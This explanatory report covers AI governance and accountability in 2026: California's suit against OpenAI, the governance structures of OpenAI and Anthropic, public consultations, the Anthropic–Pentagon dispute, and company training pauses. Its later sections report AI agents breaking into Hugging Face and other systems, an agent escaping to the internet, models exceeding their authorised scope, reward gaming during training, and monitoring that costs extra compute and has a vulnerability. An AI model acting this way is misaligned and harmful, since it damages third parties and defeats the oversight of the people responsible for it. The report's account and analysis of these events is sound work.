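Both states have since demanded such records. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served one too.

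California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the 80 incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

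The suit names both the Foundation and the company, but neither of its two claims is for breach of the 2025 conditions. One is that OpenAI competed unfairly, including by making misleading statements about its safety precautions. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger or obstruction that affects a whole community. Neither claim requires Bonta to prove that the Hugging Face attack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53.

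Nuisance law also helps with small harms spread across many people and with harms that have not happened yet, both of which private lawsuits handle badly. If an AI agent's intrusion costs each of a million people $20 in extra security, none of them will hire a lawyer, but an attorney general can sue for them all. A person who fears a future attack usually cannot sue in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". An attorney general can ask a state judge to order the removal of a dangerous condition before it injures anyone.

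Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. Local governments in California used it to sue lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019 after 19 years of litigation. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta is challenging how OpenAI tests its models, which seems closer to a factory leaking chemicals than to the sale of a product. OpenAI could reply that testing models for dangerous abilities protects the public, and the state will have to show that the company could have tested them more safely.

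The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the judge counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, about what OpenAI earned every five minutes at its August 2026 rate. Counting violations differently could produce a far larger sum. In an earlier California case about pelvic implants, judges counted individual misleading communications, and an appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, an amount that would grow with the business.

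An injunction could matter more than any of these payments. The judge could order OpenAI to keep its agents off the open internet during tests, or appoint a monitor to inspect its safeguards, which no American AI law clearly lets a regulator do. Musk waited 21 months for a verdict, and the newspapers have waited almost three years for a ruling on fair use, but Bonta could ask for a temporary order much sooner. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government body shows that it will probably win certain claims of this kind, California judges presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, and the defendant must then prove otherwise.

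## Do boards, investors or company-run consultations represent the public?

A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, while a lawsuit can take years. Directors can also read internal records that an attorney general has to subpoena. Whether they use these powers for the public's benefit depends partly on who appoints them, and at the main developers a very small group does.

| Company | Who appoints and removes the directors | Who chooses those people |
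|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation's own directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats of seven, the founders for the other three | Trustees choose new trustees; nobody chooses the founders |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Nobody |
| Meta | Shareholders, of whom Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of the votes | Nobody |
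| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Nobody |

Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk can vote as they like, and no outsider can remove them. The Foundation and the Trust have a better claim to represent the public, because each is supposed to put a mission to benefit humanity ahead of profit.

### What OpenAI's board could do in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The other four dismissed Altman without needing approval from Microsoft or any other investor. No shareholder could vote them out, so they could legally have kept their seats and refused to take him back.

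OpenAI's directors gave way within days because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave and investors wanted Altman back. The staff letter alleged that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That position had some logic, since the mission concerned humanity rather than OpenAI. But the company's value lay mostly in its staff, who were free to leave. If the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they could have built much the same models there, outside the board's legal authority.

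*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the precise causes of the dispute as contested, although an independent review found a breakdown in trust. The review also concluded that product safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit could stop a dangerous model. The episode is still the clearest case of a mission-based body overruling management at either company, because the nonprofit that dismissed Altman is now the OpenAI Foundation.

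The conditions set by the attorneys general let the Foundation's safety committee stop a release. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be correcting managers they already supervise as company directors.

### Seven founders and 50.1 per cent

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but always carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote.

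Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If every Class A holder voted for a proposal and the founders' share went against it, the proposal would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The founders hold this power while owning only roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their Class A holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares. That is about twice the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit, which Lichtenberg says amount to about 5 per cent of the company.

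Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. If no four agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders favour it by 60 to 40. The founders' 50.1 per cent would also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, which could be decades away.

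### How strong is Anthropic's Trust?

The founders' share elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to adapt corporate governance to the long-term opportunities and challenges of very powerful AI. In theory, directors chosen by disinterested trustees could more easily refuse a profitable risk than directors chosen by shareholders.

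The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him. Even then, the founders could use their share to keep him in one of the other three board seats.

The Trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026, shortly before the listing. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so he would have decided a three-to-three vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that filling one of the Trust's four seats now requires additional approval, so the Trust may be unable to fill all four alone.

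It is also unclear who could override the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. According to loops, the agreement that governs the Trust is not public, which makes these claims hard to check.

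The Trust's visible record is mostly board appointments. In October, its directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. Choosing well-regarded directors whom management welcomes does not show that the Trust would prevail in a dispute with management. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which proposes reforms to AI companies, describes the Trust as a promising early step whose resistance to shareholder pressure is unproven.

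On the four-part test for accountability, the Trust has standing and a sanction. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain major decisions, so the Trust should also have some information. It fails on public answerability because the trustees renew their own one-year terms and fill vacancies themselves. The four in office when Anthropic filed its S-1 were a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may have excellent judgment, but members of the public who disagree cannot vote against them.

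OpenAI's Foundation is slightly more accountable to the public than Anthropic's Trust. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, as the Trust's members do, but the Foundation is a charity, so elected attorneys general can take it to court. Anthropic was never a charity, and no elected official has an equivalent duty to supervise its Trust.

### What shareholders can ask for

Investors in Alphabet and Meta have used annual meetings to ask for reports on AI, including on the misinformation it may spread. These proposals are usually advisory, and the founders have enough votes to defeat them.

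Published totals can also understate support among other investors. If Zuckerberg controls 61 per cent of the votes and opposes a proposal, and everyone else votes, it can win at most 39 per cent. A result of 13 per cent would then mean that a third of the other votes were in favour (13 ÷ 39). A result of 20 per cent would look like a four-to-one defeat, but a narrow majority of the other votes would have been in favour (20 ÷ 39 = 51 per cent). The board might want to respond to that majority but would not have to.

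Such proposals are of little use to large business partners. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, and their shares carry no general vote. Suppliers have contracts instead, which set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion is due within a year. Zinner has no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to press Anthropic, but bills of that size give the company a strong reason to keep selling, regardless of who elects its directors.

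### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own plans, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI then postponed its listing, and on 4 November Brockman said the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

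A stock market listing mainly gives outsiders information. A listed company must publish regular accounts and disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Much of what the public knows about the founders' share comes from papers Anthropic had to file. Safety researchers could use later filings to compare what the company tells investors with what it tells regulators. Disclosure rules serve investors, though, so a company need not disclose a danger to the public unless it could also affect the business.

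Listing also makes one kind of lawsuit easier. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors for failing to do this only if they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. At the offer price of $83 a share, 2 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $28 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could afford that. Their case would still be difficult, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision. People harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of claim unless they own shares.

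The listing didn't give shareholders control. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the usual rules on independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, its president, sits on the board's nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before appointing a new trustee.

### How companies have consulted the public

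Some developers have asked members of the public how AI should behave. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test "democratic inputs to AI". The teams tried methods such as online deliberation, in which people discuss a question before they vote on it, and reported their results to OpenAI. The company then set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible chatbot answers to contentious questions. Its staff compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour, then changed some rules but not others.

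Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a more ambitious experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. Claude's training used a "constitution", a list of written principles against which a model judges its own answers. The experiment replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public, in four steps:

1. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to roughly represent the adult population, voted on proposed principles and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
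2. Researchers selected statements with broad support across different groups of voters.
3. Anthropic removed duplicates and reworded the rest so that it could train a model on them.
4. It trained a research model on the result and compared it with one trained on its own constitution.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The models trained on the two sets performed similarly on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test. But *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used only one clause from the exercise to train a model that it released. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with advice from outside experts.

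### How much power did Anthropic hand over?

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels framework, for how much decision-making power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. Applied to Claude's constitution, the levels would look like this:

| Level | What would happen to the public's principles |
|---|---|
| L0 | Anthropic writes the constitution alone |
| L1 | It asks the public and uses the answers as it sees fit |
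| L2 | It adopts the public's text unless it amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| L3 | It must adopt the text if that is feasible, and has no veto |
| L4 | A set event, such as a new model, automatically triggers another binding vote |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such votes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's 2023 experiment was arguably a move from L0 to L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for editing and rejecting principles in advance, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. They place Meta's Community Forums on AI, which also consult representative groups, at L1.

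A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of appointed experts, makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay on Facebook. Those decisions are at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent its users. The framework therefore also assesses whether participants are representative and well informed. Collective Constitutional AI's participants were fairly representative of the United States, though Claude has users in many other countries. The process did worse on how well informed they were. For example, one statement was that AI "should be more convenient", which gives a model little guidance.

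### Is advice better than nothing?

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, make the best case for running such processes inside companies. They argue that developers know their models better than governments do, can act faster, and have products that are used in more countries than any national law covers. A company might also prefer sharing some decisions to losing the public's trust and facing harsh regulation later. They don't claim that these processes replace government action.

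Cohen and Suzor doubt that a process controlled by the company will disperse much power. Because the company chooses the question, it can ask how politely a chatbot should refuse a request without asking whether to release the model. They cite interviews in which AI practitioners described narrow, rapid consultations that came too late to affect a product's basic purpose. An emphasis on consensus can also hide a minority's objection. Cohen and Suzor want people outside the company to be able to organise and challenge its decisions, even if the company hasn't invited them to.

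Another objection, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"*, is that public participation takes a lot of time and money, and that it would be better to make the institutions that already govern more democratic. This is persuasive for questions that a legislature can settle for every company, such as who pays when an AI agent causes damage, but less so for the thousands of small choices in a model's constitution, which parliaments are unlikely to debate.

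Even a well-run consultation at L1 falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests stronger arrangements, in which a council of experts and randomly chosen citizens holds a seat on the board, or an outside organisation owns a "golden share" that lets it block specified breaches of the mission. One board seat in seven would give the council information and a right to ask questions, though it could still lose every vote.

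A company could abolish any of these bodies if they existed only under its own policy. A promise to put certain release decisions to a citizens' council would be much harder to withdraw if attorneys general could enforce it, as they can enforce the conditions of OpenAI's restructuring.

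## Who speaks for the public when government, company and staff disagree?

The US defence department, Anthropic, and staff at Google and OpenAI all claimed to be protecting the public when they disagreed over limits on the department's use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected that the president and the American people decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic's founders and trustees were indeed unelected. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's limits and asked their own managers to hold to them.

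### Two limits and a deadline

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between the two sides. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

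In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei defended the two limits because he thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

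Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

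At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had just called Anthropic "hostile", emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

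### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see what military users typed. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

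The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two to one. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one behind the second designation covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused requests at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

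Lin had found similar evidence weak. The refusals came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive he did not name had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Nobody disputed that Amodei had since told the department the company had no objection.

The judges also disagreed about the motive. Lin attributed the punishment to Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals majority attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, and she would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

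Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Meanwhile, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans.

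National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. Other developers that insist on limits therefore now risk more than the contract they are negotiating.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. In July it said that its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's list has one more limit than Anthropic wanted. But OpenAI did not specify in its summary who decides what counts as "mass" surveillance or "directing" a weapon, and how much the limits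 restrain the department depends on that. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information obtained, though he was a competitor who had just lost his own deal.

Google's April agreement, which covers "any lawful government purpose", reportedly restricts the same two uses but gives the company no veto. These terms come from press reports rather than a published contract.

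The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the dispute was mainly over who could set the limits.

### The case for the elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that sells the military a tool it depends on and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael objected on practical grounds. He said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits, but that the department would have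 to call the company in real time to get one, even when a commander was facing an attack.

The government has a much stronger public mandate than the company or its staff. Voters elected Trump, and the Senate confirmed Hegseth, his nominee. Trump can dismiss Hegseth, Congress can impeach either man, and voters can change Congress, as they did in November. But voters can hardly judge surveillance that the government keeps secret, and foreigners whom an autonomous weapon might kill have no vote.

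The argument also justifies only part of what the government did. It supports buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier. It does not justify requiring a company that makes army boots to stop using Claude for its accounts. And if a company may decline the government's business, the argument is inconsistent with the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude.

### The case for the company's refusal

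In his public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wanted to withhold Claude only in "a narrow set of cases" where AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". On this view, a government that might exceed its mandate should have to find willing suppliers, and when a supplier refuses, the government has to explain itself.

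Nobody outside Anthropic chose its leaders or can remove them, and they are far richer than most of the public. At the price Anthropic set for its shares in November, its seven founders' holdings were worth an average of about $20 billion each. The company had broad support in the appeals court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and technology trade groups. These supporters could not authorise Anthropic to act for the public either.

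However, a company needs less authorisation to set its terms of sale than a government needs to make laws. A printer who refuses to print a ministry's leaflets isn't governing anyone, as long as the ministry can find another printer. The Pentagon soon had eight other companies to choose from. If only one developer could make a model the military needed, or if all of them insisted on the same terms, those terms would work much more like a law, even though no legislature had passed them.

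The public also cannot rely on a company's refusal for protection. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in the negotiations, and it could give up the other two without asking any citizen. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, although the company sells Claude around the world, and everyone else had no way to object.

### The case for the staff

Employees who oppose military work say they should not have to build what they think is wrong and should warn others about dangers only insiders understand. DeepMind's London staff want an individual right to refuse projects. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how AI could cause "catastrophic misuse".

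Anthropic's engineers know how Claude tends to fail, so they can warn that it is not ready to choose targets. But the company cannot read the military's prompts, so its engineers would not know if the military used Claude to compile files on American protesters. Soldiers, analysts and officials are much better placed to report that.

Employees are also unrepresentative of the public. AI researchers are few, and the salaries Belfield reported for even inexperienced specialists were at least six times what a typical full-time American worker earned at the time. Many also own shares in their employers, and those shares gain value when the company wins large customers. Critics can fairly ask why such a small and wealthy group should decide which weapons a democracy may have.

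| Who | Who chose them? | Do they resemble the public? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and defence secretary | Voters chose the president, who nominated the secretary | Not in wealth, but about half of voters chose Trump | Congress can impeach either; the president can dismiss the secretary |
| Congress | Voters in each state and district | More than the others do, though members are older and richer than most voters | Voters |
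| Anthropic's leaders | The founders chose themselves | Hardly | Nobody outside the company |
| AI company staff | Their employers | Hardly | Their employers |

Defenders of employee power reply that staff inform and delay others but do not govern them. The Google employees who resigned over classified work told the public about the contracts, and Google had to replace them, but the Pentagon was still free to use Gemini and did. Employees' wealth can even help, because somebody with savings can better afford to resign and speak out, as Jacob Coxon did.

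This reply is convincing when employees act openly, withdraw only their own labour and leave others free to do the job, but it would not excuse secret sabotage. The department warned that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model", but Lin found no real basis for that fear. The reply is also weaker if staff at every laboratory refuse together, because a delay that nobody can get round amounts to a veto. It doesn't fit OpenAI in 2023, when employees went beyond declining to work and decided who would run the company.

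### Has Congress set the limits?

Much of the disagreement is over the word "lawful". Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". If Congress has already set the right limits, a company that adds its own is overriding elected representatives. Amodei answered that the law had fallen behind the technology. If so, "any lawful use" lets the executive do anything Congress has not yet thought to forbid, even though no legislature has authorised it.

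Congress has done more to oversee policy on autonomous weapons than to set it. No American statute imposes a general ban on them. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can change its own directive. Congress requires it to report any changes, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

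Surveillance law has a clearer gap. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without one. A human analyst could follow only a few people in such data, whereas an AI system could combine it with other records to build profiles of millions. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying such data without a warrant, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The department could argue that Congress considered a limit and declined to adopt it, while Anthropic could respond that the House wanted the limit and the Senate never voted to allow the practice.

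Even where Congress has legislated, the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what a law permits. For years the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a surveillance statute, with the approval of a secret court. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in 2013 by illegally leaking documents. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it the following month. Snowden also exposed many foreign intelligence operations, so his case is a poor model for a duty to warn. But judges and legislators, not Snowden, decided what happened to the phone records, using information he had given them.

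Some AI companies say they want Congress to decide. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. If Congress openly debated autonomous weapons and voted to allow them under stated conditions, Anthropic could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law. It could still decline to sell, and an engineer could decline to build them, but both would be disagreeing with a decision made by voters' representatives.

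## What made companies pause or change course in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their AI training in the summer of 2026 without an order from a court or regulator. The immediate cause was usually an accident involving the company's own models. Staff, investigators and public alarm may have influenced how much training the companies stopped and how much they disclosed, but nobody outside the companies could prevent either one from resuming.

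### The Hugging Face attack

The AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs. In response, OpenAI restricted what its models could do inside its research systems, and Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate, according to METR. By November, California had sued OpenAI.

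### What came before each decision

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's two-week training pause to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. The company wanted time to isolate its research systems, extend its monitoring and gather better evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

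OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. The timing supports Altman. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using internet tools. It reached its conclusion about Astra more than two weeks later, on the night of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

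By contrast, OpenAI slowed Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it to hold back development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. The risk of a penalty under California's SB 53 may have been another reason to comply, though a weak one, since the fines are small and OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. After judging for itself that the safeguards were good enough, OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

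| Decision | Just before | Who was demanding it | Sanction in prospect | Company's reason | Could outsiders check or prolong it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer | Hugging Face attack | Staff wanted government pacing tools; no reported demand for this pause | SB 53 penalties; shutdown powers proposed in Congress | Secure its systems and test its models | METR and Redwood examined the monitoring, but could not prolong the pause | Its own accident (strong) |
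| Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations and some training, summer | Discovery of three break-ins by its models | No reported demand for this halt | Much the same | Improve containment and monitoring | METR review planned; no power to prolong | Its own accidents (strong) |
| OpenAI's halt to training its most capable models, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Officials were investigating; no reported demand for this halt | Lawsuits and new laws | Add safeguards first | No | Accident (strong for the timing, weak for the scope) |
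| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | No reported demand about this model | The same, plus lost customers | The model exceeded its authority in tests | No | Test results (moderate) |
| Promises to admit embedded evaluators, September | Jacob Coxon's resignation; findings on the attack | Safety researchers | Stricter regulation and lost trust | A step towards pacing AI development | Evaluators can check; the company decides whether to pause | Public alarm for Anthropic (moderate); Anthropic's promise for OpenAI (strong) |

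OpenAI's September halt is harder to explain than its first one. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run in which an agent had escaped, then paused all other tool-using work on its most capable models. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* places the halt after a series of incidents with agents. OpenAI may have feared that the same flaw existed elsewhere. By then the Federal Trade Commission and Senator Josh Hawley were also investigating, so another escape would have been much more damaging than in July. The public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

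On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Safety and commercial interest both favoured the decision, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A less obedient model would also have been embarrassing to sell, since OpenAI had just promoted the previous Astra model partly on its restraint. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs of one test, while that earlier Astra model never did.

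Anthropic promised to admit evaluators days after Coxon resigned, but public alarm cannot be the whole explanation, because the company had already let a METR researcher work inside it in March. Altman's promise has a clearer cause, since he made it on the same day as Dario Amodei's and presented it as matching Anthropic's commitment.

### Pauses without public pressure

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several decisions to stop or redirect work before the incidents of July. In February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to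 security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways its tests had not covered, then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

A company has its own reasons to stop work when a model learns to cheat or the company's systems are vulnerable to attack, just as a factory has reasons to halt a faulty production line. The summer pauses at both companies were partly of this kind, and no public campaign was demanding them. Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended higher-risk training for several weeks. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments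 still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

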